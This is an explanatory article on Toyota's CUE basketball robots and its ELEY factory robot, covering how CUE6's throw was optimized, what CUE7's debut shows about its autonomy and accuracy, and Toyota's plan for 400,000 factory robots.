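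The inverter in the motor driver caused the errors. It controls the motor by switching its current on and off very quickly. Two pieces of metal close to each other act as a small capacitor even when they aren't designed to, an effect called stray capacitance. A sudden change of voltage in one piece then drives a little current into the other. In CUE6, noise from the inverter crossed into the encoder's line this way and corrupted the signal. The team changed how the line was connected, which blocked the noise, and the errors stopped.

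The robot could now throw at full power, but the ball still fell 1.5 m short. Judging by Toyota's two simulated speeds, the robot was throwing at about 15.7 m/s and needed another 0.6 m/s.

### Letting a program choose the throws

In Suwa's description, given by Toyota, each of CUE6's joints follows a curve of positions over time during a throw, and four numbers define that curve. These could be, for instance, the joint's starting angle, its final angle, when it starts to move and how long the movement takes. The numbers for all the joints together define the throw.

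The three joints of the right arm alone have 12 such numbers. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take a trillion throws, or about 380,000 years at CUE3's pace of one throw every 12 seconds.

Suwa used Bayesian optimization instead. This is a form of black-box optimization, the same general approach that the test platform's engineers used to match their simulated joints to the real ones. Unlike other forms, Bayesian optimization also tracks the uncertainty about everything the program has not yet tried, and uses this to get as much as possible out of each trial.

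Here is a small made-up example with a single number, the delay between the start of the shoulder's movement and the start of the elbow's. Everything else stays the same, and the aim is the highest ball speed. The engineers begin with three throws:

- a delay of 10 ms gives 14.8 m/s
- a delay of 50 ms gives 15.6 m/s
- a delay of 90 ms gives 15.2 m/s

The program assumes that similar delays lead to similar speeds. From this it calculates a prediction for every other delay, along with an uncertainty that is small close to a delay it has tried and grows further away. The usual tool for this is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown curve as one of many possible smooth curves and keeps those that pass through the measured points. If speeds typically vary by 0.5 m/s around an average of 15 m/s, and the curve bends over distances of about 25 ms, the results look like this:

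| Delay | Predicted speed | Uncertainty | Prediction plus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 15.23 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 15.63 m/s |
| 60 ms | 15.60 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 15.88 m/s |
| 70 ms | 15.50 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 15.90 m/s |
| 100 ms | 15.10 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 15.46 m/s |

A simple rule is to choose the delay with the highest number in the last column for the next trial, which is 70 ms. The predicted speed is slightly higher at 60 ms, but the throw at 50 ms has already reduced the uncertainty there, so the result is less likely to be much better than predicted.

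Suppose the robot then throws with a delay of 70 ms and reaches 15.7 m/s. The program recalculates the curve with all four results. The best point now lies between 50 and 70 ms, and the curve predicts 15.74 m/s at 60 ms with an uncertainty of only 0.03 m/s, so the program tries 60 ms next. It repeats this process until the expected improvement from further trials is too small to justify the wear on the robot.

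With 12 or more numbers the calculation is the same, but there are many more untested combinations, so the program needs more trials. It may also find a good throw but miss a better one among the combinations it didn't test. Toyota doesn't give the number of trials or say whether they took place on the real robot or in simulation.

Besides speed, Suwa's team looked at each motor's margin, the difference between the torque it used and the most it could produce, and at how much the margins differed from each other. The fastest throw might push one motor to its limit while the others work well below theirs. If the shoulder, elbow and wrist have 5, 40 and 45 per cent of their torque to spare, the average is 30 per cent, but the shoulder is nearly at its limit. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 18 percentage points, whereas it would be zero if all three had 30 per cent to spare.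 Taking this spread into account steered the search towards throws that shared the load among the motors.

### Ten degrees at the waist

The program could search only the movements the engineers had given it. It started with the right arm and the legs, but the ball's speed eventually stopped improving. The engineers then considered movements of the whole body and found that tilting the waist back by about 10 degrees made the ball faster. They added the tilt and optimized the arm's three joints again, and the throw reached 16.4 m/s, just above the target.

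Toyota doesn't explain why the tilt helped. If the upper body swings forwards again during the throw, it carries the shoulder with it and adds its speed to the arm's. If it stays tilted, the arm can push more upwards, which may suit its joints better. People found the tilt by reconsidering the problem, and the program then calculated how best to use it.

The search made the throw powerful enough to reach the basket, but not necessarily accurate. Going by Toyota's two simulated speeds, a 1 per cent error in speed at this distance moves the ball by about 40 cm. The first attempt at the record hit the rim. heise online's *Toyota's humanoid robot achieves Guinness record in basketball long throw* reports that the robot then readjusted automatically. Chris Matthews, an American shooting coach who met CUE6 in Japan, also told Hunter that it "self-calibrates for the next shot", though he added that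 it never misses, which would make calibration largely unnecessary. The engineers don't mention such a correction in their own account. It could be as simple as measuring the miss and changing the speed in proportion, without searching for a new throwing motion.

### What CUE7 may have inherited

CUE7's shot looked quite ordinary. Seisanzai Japan reported that the arm followed through after the smooth lift from chest height and the release. The follow-through came too late to affect the ball, but it shows that the arm was not braking hard at release. If it had been, a small difference in timing would have changed the ball's speed.

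The robot shoots only while standing in place, so the free-throw calculation applies directly, without adding a running speed to the ball's. But a robot that balances on two wheels never stands completely still. If its body is drifting backwards at 3 cm/s when the ball leaves the hand, the ball lands nearly 3 cm short, which uses up the leeway of the 50-degree throw. The software can allow for a sway that is the same on every shot, or measure the sway and correct for it. Sway was less of a problem for CUE6, which had four wheels.

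CUE7 still uses model predictive control, as CUE6 did, but the team says it started again from scratch, so the rest of CUE6's throw may not have carried over. The racing batteries that Fox News mentioned are probably not new, because Nomi told Hunter that CUE6 already used cells from racing-car batteries. CUE7 still has wheels, so it can turn to face the basket as CUE6 did, but its stereo camera is in the head rather than the chest.

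The spring is the part Toyota is least likely to have kept in CUE7. A free throw takes about a fifth of the energy of the record shot, and a strong elbow spring would hinder dribbling because the motor would have to work against it every time the arm bent. The flight simulation and Bayesian optimization are easier to reuse, since the ball is the same and the search works on any robot whose throw depends on a few numbers. There is no evidence that Toyota reused them. The team could equally have trained the shot by reinforcement learning or had the planner compute it, and any of these methods could produce a motion that looks smooth from the stands.

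Toyota's published research on reinforcement learning deals with walking and dribbling, and the announcement about CUE7's onboard computer mentions only dribbling. The robot made its second public appearance at a trade fair in June 2026, for which Robot Technology Japan's *EVENT PLANNED BY ORGANIZER* advertised a free-throw demonstration by a robot that "recognizes the position of the goal and calculates the precise force needed". This matches what Nomi had said about CUE6, but it would fit almost any robot that shoots at a basket. The programme also included a seminar with Nomi, but neither Toyota nor the organiser appears to have published what he said there about the shot.

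## How autonomous and how accurate the robot has been shown to be

Fox News reported that CUE7 performed "without any human input" but gave no source for this. Its quote from Nomi is about the value of testing a robot in the "inherently uncertain environment of a basketball arena". Taken literally, "without any human input" would mean that nobody pressed a start button, set the order of the show or handed the robot a ball. "Autonomous" usually means only that nobody steered the movements as they happened.

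Spectators could see much the same show under four different arrangements:

- A person controls the robot remotely and decides on each movement as it happens.
- The robot replays a recorded movement, whatever its sensors detect.
- People fix the order of the steps in advance, and the robot adapts each movement to its sensor readings.
- The robot also chooses what to do next, for example whether to shoot or to keep dribbling.

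The third fits the reports best, although the evidence differs from one part of the show to the next.

CUE7 must have kept its own balance, because a recording of its movements couldn't correct for the small disturbances that make every run different, and nobody would trust an operator with a joystick to make the corrections many times a second. But the published accounts don't rule out that an operator steered it around the court, as a rider steers a Segway that balances itself.

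Remote control is much less likely for the dribble, because an operator would have to time every push to within a few hundredths of a second. But a few clean bounces are weak evidence that the robot was watching the ball, since the Unitree G1 in Hong Kong completed 8 of 10 dribbling tests without sensing the ball at all. The supplier of the onboard computer, リョーサン菱洋 (Ryosan Ryoyo), provides better evidence. It described autonomous dribbling as the aim of Toyota's research, though it did not say the robot dribbled autonomously in April.

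The free throw is the part of the demonstration that the robot could most easily have done by replaying a stored throw. The rim is always the same height and the same distance from the line, so a robot that stops on the right spot can score with a throw planned in advance. Robot Technology Japan describes the robot as aiming each shot afresh, which is probably true, but the April free throw didn't test this. A test would require someone outside the team to choose, without warning, where on the court the robot shoots from.

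There is no sign that CUE7 chose what to do next. It had no opponents or teammates, so it had few options. Stuff pointed out that the robot hasn't yet shown its skills on a packed court.

За рулем reports that Toyota has shown CUE7 making the victory gestures that players exchange after a good shot. If the robot makes them only when the ball goes in, either it can detect a basket or someone triggers them. The reports don't say what it did after its missed three-pointer, which might have shown whether it celebrates only after baskets.

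### What nobody has said about the operators

Toyota hasn't said who or what started each step, or who supplied the ball. After the free throw, the ball dropped through a net more than 4 m from the robot, which then attempted a three-pointer. Most likely a team member fetched the ball or handed over another one. Only TechEBlog suggests that the robot can pick a ball up off the floor.

The public knows exactly how people helped CUE3 because Guinness World Records described the help and put "assisted" in the record's title. CUE7 has had no comparable outside observer.

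It is also unclear whether an operator could step in. Toyota very probably had someone ready to stop the robot, as it should with a 74 kg machine near spectators. That wouldn't make the robot less autonomous unless the person took over. Cutting the power with an ordinary emergency switch would make a two-wheeled robot fall, so the operator may instead have had a command that brought it to a controlled stop.

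### What one free throw can show

If a robot makes each free throw with the same probability *p*, and one result doesn't affect the chances of the next, the probability of making *n* in a row is *pⁿ*.

Statisticians can turn this around and ask how low *p* could be without making the observed run very surprising. The usual standard is a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound, the value of *p* at which a perfect run of that length would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

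*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

CUE7 made one free throw in one attempt in April. A robot with a success rate of 5 per cent would do the same one time in 20. CUE3 made 2,020 shots in 2,020 attempts, and a robot would need a success rate of about 99.85 per cent (0.05^(1/2020)) to have a one-in-20 chance of matching that.

| Free throws made without a miss | Lower bound on the success rate | Time needed at CUE3's pace |
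|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 74% | 2 minutes |
| 29 | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 59 | 95% | 12 minutes |
| 299 | 99% | 1 hour |
| 2,020 | 99.85% | 6 hours 35 minutes |

CUE7 may well score more often than the 5 per cent bound, since Toyota presumably wouldn't put a robot that scored one time in 20 in front of 8,400 people. But a team's willingness to try a shot in public isn't a reliable guide to the success rate, because the team let CUE3 shoot from the centre line at its debut after it had missed every such shot in rehearsal. The free throw is better evidence than a promotional video in one respect, because it happened live and nobody could discard failed takes.

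Carscoops' *Toyota Made A Robot That Puts NBA Superstars To Shame* (2026) goes far beyond the evidence. One successful free throw does little to distinguish a professional from a decent amateur, because a player who makes 90 per cent of free throws is only 1.8 times as likely to make a single one as a player who makes 50 per cent.

### Why the 2,020 free throws don't settle it either

CUE3's throws were about as alike as people could make them, with the same spot, the same basket and a team member placing each ball. It is more doubtful that the throws were independent of one another. Toyota's team recalled that a badly adjusted CUE could miss 30 shots in a row. If each shot had an independent 50 per cent chance of going in, 30 straight misses would happen about once in a billion tries, so those misses clearly had a common cause, such as a wrong setting.

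The 2,020 throws show that CUE3 almost never missed on that day, in that gym, once the team had adjusted it well. They don't show how often the team could adjust it that well. The successes may all have depended on the same good adjustment, so for this question the whole session counts as a single trial, and one success in one trial again gives a lower bound of 5 per cent. The team also tested the robot with 200 throws beforehand, but later models still failed in rehearsal.

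None of this carries over to CUE7, which has a new body and balances while it throws.

### The missed three-pointer and the comparison with CUE6

A single missed attempt shows as little about accuracy as a single success. By the same reasoning, CUE7's miss from the three-point line shows only that its success rate there is probably below 95 per cent.

Seisanzai Japan's judgement that CUE7 shoots slightly less accurately than CUE6 is better evidence of CUE7's accuracy than the miss. The magazine gives no percentages for either robot and doesn't say who made the comparison, but it had interviewed Nomi, and the article is otherwise flattering. If the judgement is right, it must be based on practice sessions. The team would need about 430 shots from each robot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 95 and 90 per cent accuracy.

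The magazine says this doesn't make CUE7 a step backward, because Toyota built it for versatility rather than for shooting alone. That is a reasonable trade for a robot meant to play basketball one day. So far, though, most of that versatility is only expected from the new body. CUE5 and CUE6 could already move, dribble and shoot, and Toyota hasn't published a cornering speed or any other measurement that shows how much better CUE7 moves.

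### Records and the 25-metre claim

CUE7 holds neither of the CUE series' Guinness records, which Toyota Times dates to 2019 and 2024. Carscoops credits CUE7 with the record free throws in its summary, but gives the right year for them in its main text.

Müller (2026), in *Toyota CUE7*, an article for the technology site Notebookcheck, credits the 24.55 m shot to CUE5 instead of CUE6. The headline reads that CUE7 "makes shots from 25 meters", but in the text Müller writes only that Toyota designed the robot for shots of up to 25 m and that it is "expected" to score from that distance. Müller's source is a video from the German news channel WELT.

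Toyota Times gives no such range. The longest shot reported from CUE7's debut is the three-pointer, which missed. CUE6 needed an elbow spring and months of work to come close to that range, and CUE7 has smaller motors. Most likely, somebody rounded up CUE6's record and attributed it to CUE7.

Toyota's publicity has also exaggerated CUE's accuracy. The third instalment of Toyota's development diary introduces CUE as a robot that "scores 100 out of 100 shots", then describes how CUE4 failed to score at all in rehearsal.

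### Does it learn from a miss?

Fox News wrote that if CUE7 misses, "it learns from that attempt and adjusts on the next one". TechEBlog made a similar claim, and Landes, in *Toyota’s CUE7 Robot Uses Basketball to Train for Manufacturing*, listed learning from failures among the robot's main achievements. None of the three cites a statement from Toyota to support the claim.

Toyota's engineers did the reinforcement learning in simulation. When a policy failed on the real test platform, they retrained it before trying again; the robot did not retrain itself between attempts.

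CUE7 could still correct its aim without learning in this sense, by changing the speed of the next throw in proportion to the miss. This correction helps when the error repeats but makes the throws less accurate when the error is random.

Suppose the robot aims perfectly, but its throws scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and a throw can be off by up to 3 cm either way and still go in without touching the rim. About 68 per cent of its throws are then clean. If the robot corrects for the full error after every throw, each new throw combines its own random error with the reverse of the previous throw's random error. The scatter grows to 3 × √2, or 4.2 cm, and the share of clean shots falls to about 52 per cent. It would therefore be better to program the robot to change its aim only slightly after one miss, or to wait for several misses on the same side.

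The debut doesn't show whether CUE7 does any of this, because no one reported a later shot to compare with the missed three-pointer.

### Nomi's limits and the next steps

CUE7 can so far dribble and shoot only while standing still, and Nomi's next aims are dribbling on the run and catching passes.

Both are much harder than what the robot did in April. At 2 m/s, roughly the speed given for CUE5, a robot covers 1.4 m during each 0.7-second dribble. On a straight path, the hand has to send the ball forwards at the robot's speed. In a turn, the ball keeps going straight after it leaves the hand while the robot curves away. On a curve with a radius of 1.5 m, the robot turns about 46 degrees in the 0.6 seconds before it touches the ball again. If the robot pushed the ball straight ahead, the ball would end up about 45 cm outside the robot's path. The robot therefore has to push the ball inwards,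 so it must decide where to go at least one bounce in advance.

A pass thrown at 8 m/s from 5 m away arrives after about 0.6 seconds. In that time the robot has to detect the ball, predict its path and get both hands there. If the camera images are delayed by 50 milliseconds, the ball has already moved 40 cm from the position they show. The impact is less of a problem because it would set a 74 kg robot with freely turning wheels rolling backwards at about 6 cm/s, which the balance controller should be able to handle.

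Some newspapers have reported plans beyond Nomi's list of next steps, which doesn't include opponents. Beas wrote in August that Toyota is already preparing to have CUE7 compete against humans, and За рулем wrote that a future version will have fully humanlike hands and interact with people on the court. The two articles appeared within days of each other and give the robot the same doubtful weight, 78 kg, so they may share a source.

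Nobody appears to have published how many free throws CUE7 took or made at the Robot Technology Japan fair in June 2026. The fair opened on 11 June at Aichi Sky Expo, near Nagoya, and was still admitting visitors to the robot area on 13 June. If the robot gave its free-throw demonstration on all three days, it may have taken dozens or even hundreds of shots, and even a spectator's count would have been better evidence of its accuracy than anything now public. No later appearance seems to have produced a count either.

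### What a measured test looks like

Table tennis is a useful comparison because researchers have tested the limits of robots in proper matches. In 2024, Google DeepMind's robot won 13 of 29 matches against people of different levels, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace has since achieved much more. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals (Gizmodo, 2026). In spring 2026 it beat eight of the nine professionals it played, including Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April. The totals probably differ because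 the second covers only ranked players.

Nine opponents is a small sample, and the one-sided lower bound on the win rate for eight wins in nine is about 57 per cent. But each match consists of many points against a person trying to make the robot fail, and no fixed sequence of movements could cope with that. The robot also has to choose its shots to win. A match therefore tests both autonomy and skill, while a free throw on an empty court is weak evidence of either.

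Sony's team also disclosed the conditions Ace played under. Ace is a six-jointed arm on a stage that slides in two directions, and according to Fortune (2026) it uses nine cameras placed around the court. CUE7 carries its sensors on its body, which is harder. Mukai and colleagues also list the exceptions to the official rules: for safety, players may not enter the opponent's side of the court, and the two sides don't swap ends.

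*Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026), a separate paper on the robot's serves, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 51.5 to 58.7 per cent for the robot's chance of winning a point on its own serve. An interval that narrow requires roughly 700 serves. Professionals win about 53 per cent of points on their serve against each other, which is within the interval. The data therefore support the claim that Ace serves about as effectively as a professional, but not that it serves better.

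*HITTER* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot with a table-tennis bat returned 24 of 26 balls (92 per cent) thrown across a wide area, which gives a lower bound of about 78 per cent for its return rate. The robot also kept up a rally of 106 consecutive shots with a person. If half of those shots were the robot's and it returned 92 per cent of balls, the chance of a rally that long would be only about 1.4 per cent. The balls in the rally were probably easier, so it is weaker evidence of the robot's general ability than the shorter test.

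Toyota could run a similar test of CUE7 in an afternoon. The team would announce the number of shots in advance, let an outsider choose spots on the court, and report every miss and any help people gave the robot. At CUE3's pace, 59 free throws and 59 three-pointers would take less than half an hour.

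## What the project is for, and Toyota's plans for factory robots

The volunteers who started CUE wanted to learn AI from scratch. Tomohiro Nomi told Toyota Times in 2022 that they also hoped people would grow by attempting something difficult and that this would help them in their regular jobs. Their first goal was to show the robot at a free event, where they could excuse any mishap by saying they were amateurs. The project has continued to train people from other fields, including two of the engineers behind CUE6's record.

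Later, the team wanted to give something back to basketball. Nomi recalled worrying that a robot didn't belong on the court and that the team was causing trouble for players and staff. He was pleased when an Alvark player introduced CUE on social media as a teammate. The league, the Japanese basketball association and FIBA all supported the robot over the years, and Nomi said the team wanted to repay them.

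Nomi added a research purpose for CUE7. He told Fox News that an arena was a valuable place to test a robot based on reinforcement learning because conditions there are uncertain. But CUE7 had a flat court to itself in April, so the test was milder than "uncertain" suggests. In the same statement, which didn't mention factories, Nomi said the team would keep developing "robots that inspire and bring joy to people".

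### Publicity or preparation for manufacturing

Toyota Times, the company's own outlet, wrote in 2022 that promoting Toyota's technology had never been the project's goal, though the article itself does so. The claim is believable for the early days, when the members worked in their own time and nearly stopped after one event. It is less believable for the later shows, which Toyota employees put on as part of their jobs for a club closely tied to the company. Nomi said that once CUE was registered as an Alvark player, the team carried the reputations of both Toyota and the club.

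Fox News gave a different purpose. It wrote that Toyota chose basketball because the sport tests aiming, coordination and control of force at once, and that CUE7 uses the same AI Toyota is developing for manufacturing. Landes's headline also described the robot as using basketball "to train for manufacturing". Neither article names a factory project that has used anything from CUE.

The claim about why Toyota chose basketball also contradicts Toyota's history of the project, in which the idea came from a line in *Slam Dunk*. Basketball may have turned out to be a good test, but nobody picked it for that reason in 2017. The best support for a link with Toyota's other work is Nomi's hope that the members would learn something useful for their jobs, but that hope concerns their skills, not the robot's software.

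### ELEY, the factory robot

Toyota has a separate factory robot called ELEY, short for "Embodied Learning robot for Enhanced Yield". The company's Frontier Research Center, which also develops CUE, built ELEY to work next to people on production sites.

ELEY weighs about 50 kg, moves on wheels and has two-fingered hands, according to 李 in *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*, a Chinese news article based on a Nikkei Asia report. Dexter (2026) adds in *Toyota Land Cruiser и RAV4 будут собирать роботы* that the robot can run on battery or mains power, pick up parts, move them between containers and handle fabric.

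ELEY's unusual feature is its arms. Toshihide Yamada, one of the robot's developers, explains their design in Toyota's *Changing the Future Through Gentle Touch*. He had worked on the Human Support Robot (HSR), a household helper that Toyota unveiled in 2012. When the HSR reached for an object and was slightly off target, the contact put unexpected forces on its arm and sometimes damaged it.

The gears were the cause. Robot joints usually combine a small, fast motor with gears that slow it down and multiply its torque. With a gear ratio of 100:1, anyone who pushes the arm has to spin the motor 100 times as fast as the joint turns, and the motor's inertia feels 100², or 10,000, times as large. If the spinning part of the motor has an inertia of 0.00005 kg m², it adds 0.5 kg m² at the joint, which feels like an extra 2 kg to a hand pushing half a metre away. ELEY's joints have stronger motors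 and gear ratios of 10:1 or less. Even if such a motor has four times the inertia, the same hand feels at most an extra 80 g.

An early prototype with these joints could press a cup onto the floor and open a door by its handle without large forces building up, but it didn't reach its target positions accurately enough. For ELEY, the engineers removed the wires and resin belts that had driven the joints. They also added shoulder blades, which people use to push things or open jars, and gave the arms the proportions of an average Japanese man so the robot could copy human movements more easily.

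### Learning from demonstrations

Toyota's dribbling robot and ELEY both learn from recordings of people, but in different ways. For dribbling, the recording only set the standard for the reward, and the simulated robot had to find the right commands by trial and error.

In the simplest form of learning from demonstrations, called behaviour cloning, the recording itself supplies the right answers:

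1. A person does the job many times while sensors record what the robot would see and how the hand moves.
2. A program cuts the recordings into pairs, each made up of an observation *oᵢ* and the action *aᵢ* that the person took next.
3. Training adjusts a neural network π until its predictions are close to the person's actions, usually by minimising the average of |π(*oᵢ*) − *aᵢ*|².
4. The robot feeds its own camera images and joint readings into the network, makes the predicted movement, and repeats this many times a second.
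5. Where it fails, people record more demonstrations and the engineers train the network again.

If the worker moved the gripper 12 mm to the left and the network predicts 9 mm, that example contributes an error of 3², or 9. The network learns only to copy what the person did and gets no reward for folding a shirt well or getting a part into its hole.

Teaching a robot from recordings of people works best when the robot can carry out the same actions. Dexter reports that workers on some of Toyota's lines already do their usual jobs with grippers shaped like ELEY's fingers, while a system records the movement and force. The recording shows where ELEY's own fingers should go, and an ordinary controller can move the arm there. A recording of a person dribbling shows how a human arm moves, but not which motor commands would keep a robot upright while it pushes a ball, so the robot has to learn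 those by trial and error.

Demonstrations have an advantage with soft materials because engineers can record them using real cloth, whereas training with rewards in simulation would require a realistic model of how cloth wrinkles and droops.

The weakness of behaviour cloning is that small errors can add up. If the robot drifts into a position that no worker was ever in, the network has no example to follow and may drift further. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each second, the robot would get through a one-minute job without drifting only about 55 per cent of the time (0.99⁶⁰). A robot trained by simulated trial and error constantly gets into bad positions and learns to recover from them. Engineers who use demonstrations have to record recoveries deliberately or collect the robot's failures. Yamada says his group plans to turn both successes and failures into training data.

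In the blog post *トヨタのELEYロボット40万台導入はどういう技術で可能になるのか？* (今泉, 2026), the consultant Daisuke Imaizumi writes that ELEY uses large behaviour models developed by the Toyota Research Institute, Toyota's AI laboratory in the United States. These models apply the design of large language models to movement and learn which actions are probable in a given situation. Yamada confirms that ELEY learns by imitation but doesn't name the model.

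Learning probabilities avoids a problem with averaging. If half the workers reach 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half reach 10 cm to the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, into the obstacle. A model that has learned that both paths are common can pick either one.

In September 2026, ELEY folded T-shirts at Toyota's European headquarters. According to 李, it was nearly perfect after two weeks and about 1,500 rounds of training. 今泉 (Imaizumi) describes these rounds as demonstrations by workers, whereas Dexter calls them attempts. If they were demonstrations, people recorded about 150 each working day, or roughly one every three minutes. That is a lot of work for a single task, though far less practice than a simulated robot gets. "Nearly perfect" is hard to interpret because the reports omit how many shirts were in the test and whether they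 were all the same size and fabric.

### The plan for 400,000 robots

Toyota announced with its half-year results on 5 November 2026 that robotics, including factory automation, would become a core business, according to Jiji Press's *(Update) Toyota's April-Sept. Net Profit Up for 1st Time in 3 Yrs* (2026). A new division will supply robots to manufacturing and other industries, Gasgoo reported in *Toyota Raises Full-Year Profit Forecast, Plans $89B Shareholder Returns Over 5.5 Years* (2026).

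Toyota has announced the division, which will start work in January 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *トヨタ、通期営業益予想を3兆9000億円に上げ 関税負担軽減で北米が黒字に* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the results presentation. Chiang (2026), in *Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data*, calls the division Toyota Robotics and describes it as already established.

The figure of 400,000 robots predates the division. Toyota gave it to investors in September, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Toyota estimates factory automation could cost $6.4 billion per year from 2028*. Toyota estimated that it, its group companies and its major suppliers would need about that many robots to automate their factories, and that modernising the factories could cost 1 trillion yen a year from 2028. It did not say whether the investment would definitely go ahead or how many years it would last.

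In *「トヨタロボティクス」追記版*, Imaizumi (今泉, 2026) summarizes the November presentation, giving the period as 2028 to 2040 and dividing the total into 150,000 robots for Toyota and its group and 250,000 for suppliers. Neither Reuters nor Jiji Press gives the end date or the division, so both remain unconfirmed.

李 instead assigns the 250,000 to group companies, leaving none for suppliers. Reuters includes major suppliers in the total, so Imaizumi's version is more likely to be right.

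| Claim | Best source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 400,000 robots needed | Reuters | Confirmed as an estimate |
| 1 trillion yen a year from 2028 | Reuters | Confirmed as a possible cost |
| New robotics division | Gasgoo | Announced |
| Period ends in 2040 | 今泉 | Unconfirmed |
| 150,000 for Toyota and its group, 250,000 for suppliers | 今泉 | Unconfirmed |
| All 400,000 are humanoid | Dexter | Contradicted by Reuters |

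Reuters reports that the 400,000 total includes humanoid and non-humanoid robots, and replacements for existing machines as well as new ones, so an ordinary welding arm that replaces a worn-out one would count. Imaizumi's summary adds that the figure combines robots Toyota makes with robots it buys. Dexter, however, writes that all 400,000 will be humanoid ELEY robots, and the title of Imaizumi's post suggests the same. Nobody has published a separate figure for ELEYs.

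The total comes to about 31,000 robots a year if spread evenly over 2028 to 2040. The yearly trillion yen covers modernising whole factories, so dividing it by the number of robots, which gives more than 30 million yen each, would be a misleading estimate of their price.

Many of the 150,000 robots may replace older robots, so comparing their number with Toyota's factory workforce, as Dexter's headline does, is weak evidence that they will take half the jobs. Executive vice-president Hiroki Nakajima said the aim was for robots to exist alongside people instead of replacing them, according to 李, but Toyota has not published a forecast of how many workers its factories will need.

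### What has moved between the projects

Toyota lists CUE and ELEY together under "Partner Robot Technology", along with mascot robots and a hospital delivery robot. In 2022 Takayoshi Tsujimoto, who managed the development of CUE5's control systems, worked in the research centre's R-Frontier Division, which also includes Yamada's factory robotics group. No published account names anyone who moved from CUE to ELEY, though engineers in the same division can easily share advice and tools.

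Toyota and the press do describe other transfers, which makes the gap more noticeable:

| What moved | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous navigation | HSR | Potaro, the hospital delivery robot |
| Object recognition, decision-making and movement | HSR | KumiPro, a factory robot at Toyota Motor East Japan |
| Lessons about contact with objects | HSR | ELEY |
| Battery technology | Motorsport | CUE7 |
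| Engineers | Semiconductors and vehicle safety | CUE6 |
| Dribbling method | Legged test platform | CUE (planned) |

CUE appears only as a recipient. Yamada traces ELEY to the HSR and doesn't mention the basketball robots. Yoichi Miyazaki, Toyota's chief financial officer, said the company's plants, skilled workers and production system are the foundation for robots that learn from workers, according to Barchart's *Toyota Motor Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

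Toyota may well have reused work from CUE in factory robots without publishing it, since companies rarely describe everything they reuse. The most plausible candidate is the work of matching a simulation to a real robot, because measuring joint friction and allowing for delayed camera images would help with any arm. But Toyota's engineers developed these methods on the legged test platform, so they could apply them to a factory robot from there, without CUE playing any part.

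CUE7's balancing would be of little use to ELEY if ELEY's wheeled base stays upright on its own, as Imaizumi's description suggests. CUE6's spring and optimized throw solved a problem that factories rarely have.

### A basketball and an assembly line

A robot that dribbles well has learned some skills that are useful in a factory, such as tracking a moving object with a camera and timing its hand movements accurately. Assembly also requires skills that basketball tests less, starting with the control of contact. When CUE7 shoots, its movements after the release don't affect the shot. When it dribbles, its hand touches a soft ball for about a tenth of a second, and a position error of 2 mm makes almost no difference.

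An error of 2 mm can matter a great deal when an arm brings two metal parts together. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, that error presses the parts together with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg sack. An arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre would press with only 2 newtons.

To push in a plug that needs 50 newtons, the softer arm has to aim 5 cm beyond the socket, and if the plug slips, the hand shoots forward. ELEY therefore has to yield to unexpected forces while still applying the intended ones. Yamada says ELEY has yet to match the world's best robots in three areas, including repeatability, the ability to bring the hand to the same position every time.

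He also lists reliability over long hours and, third, the data infrastructure for learning. To see why reliability matters, suppose a robot does one job a minute for two eight-hour shifts, or 960 jobs a day. At a 99 per cent success rate, it would fail nearly ten times a day, and each failure could hold up the line or damage a part. CUE3's 2,020 free throws would be about two days of such work. CUE7 performs for a few minutes at a time, and a miss does spectators no harm.

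People also stand much closer to a factory robot than they did to CUE7 in April, when the court was cleared and its operators could keep spectators away. ELEY is meant to share a workspace with people, so its low weight and yielding joints matter more than they would on a cleared court. At a walking pace of 1 m/s, a 50 kg robot has 25 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 37 joules for CUE7. Imaizumi writes that ELEY needs no safety fence, but Yamada claims only that contact is gentler. A yielding arm can still injure someone if it is holding a sharp part.

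Finally, CUE7 handles one kind of object. The rules fix the size, weight and bounce of a basketball within narrow limits, yet Nomi still considers a change of ball difficult. A car factory has bolts, rubber hoses, cables and trim, and the parts change with each new model. A controller tuned to one ball doesn't help with a cable that bends differently each time someone picks it up, so Toyota is collecting demonstrations from the people who already do the job.
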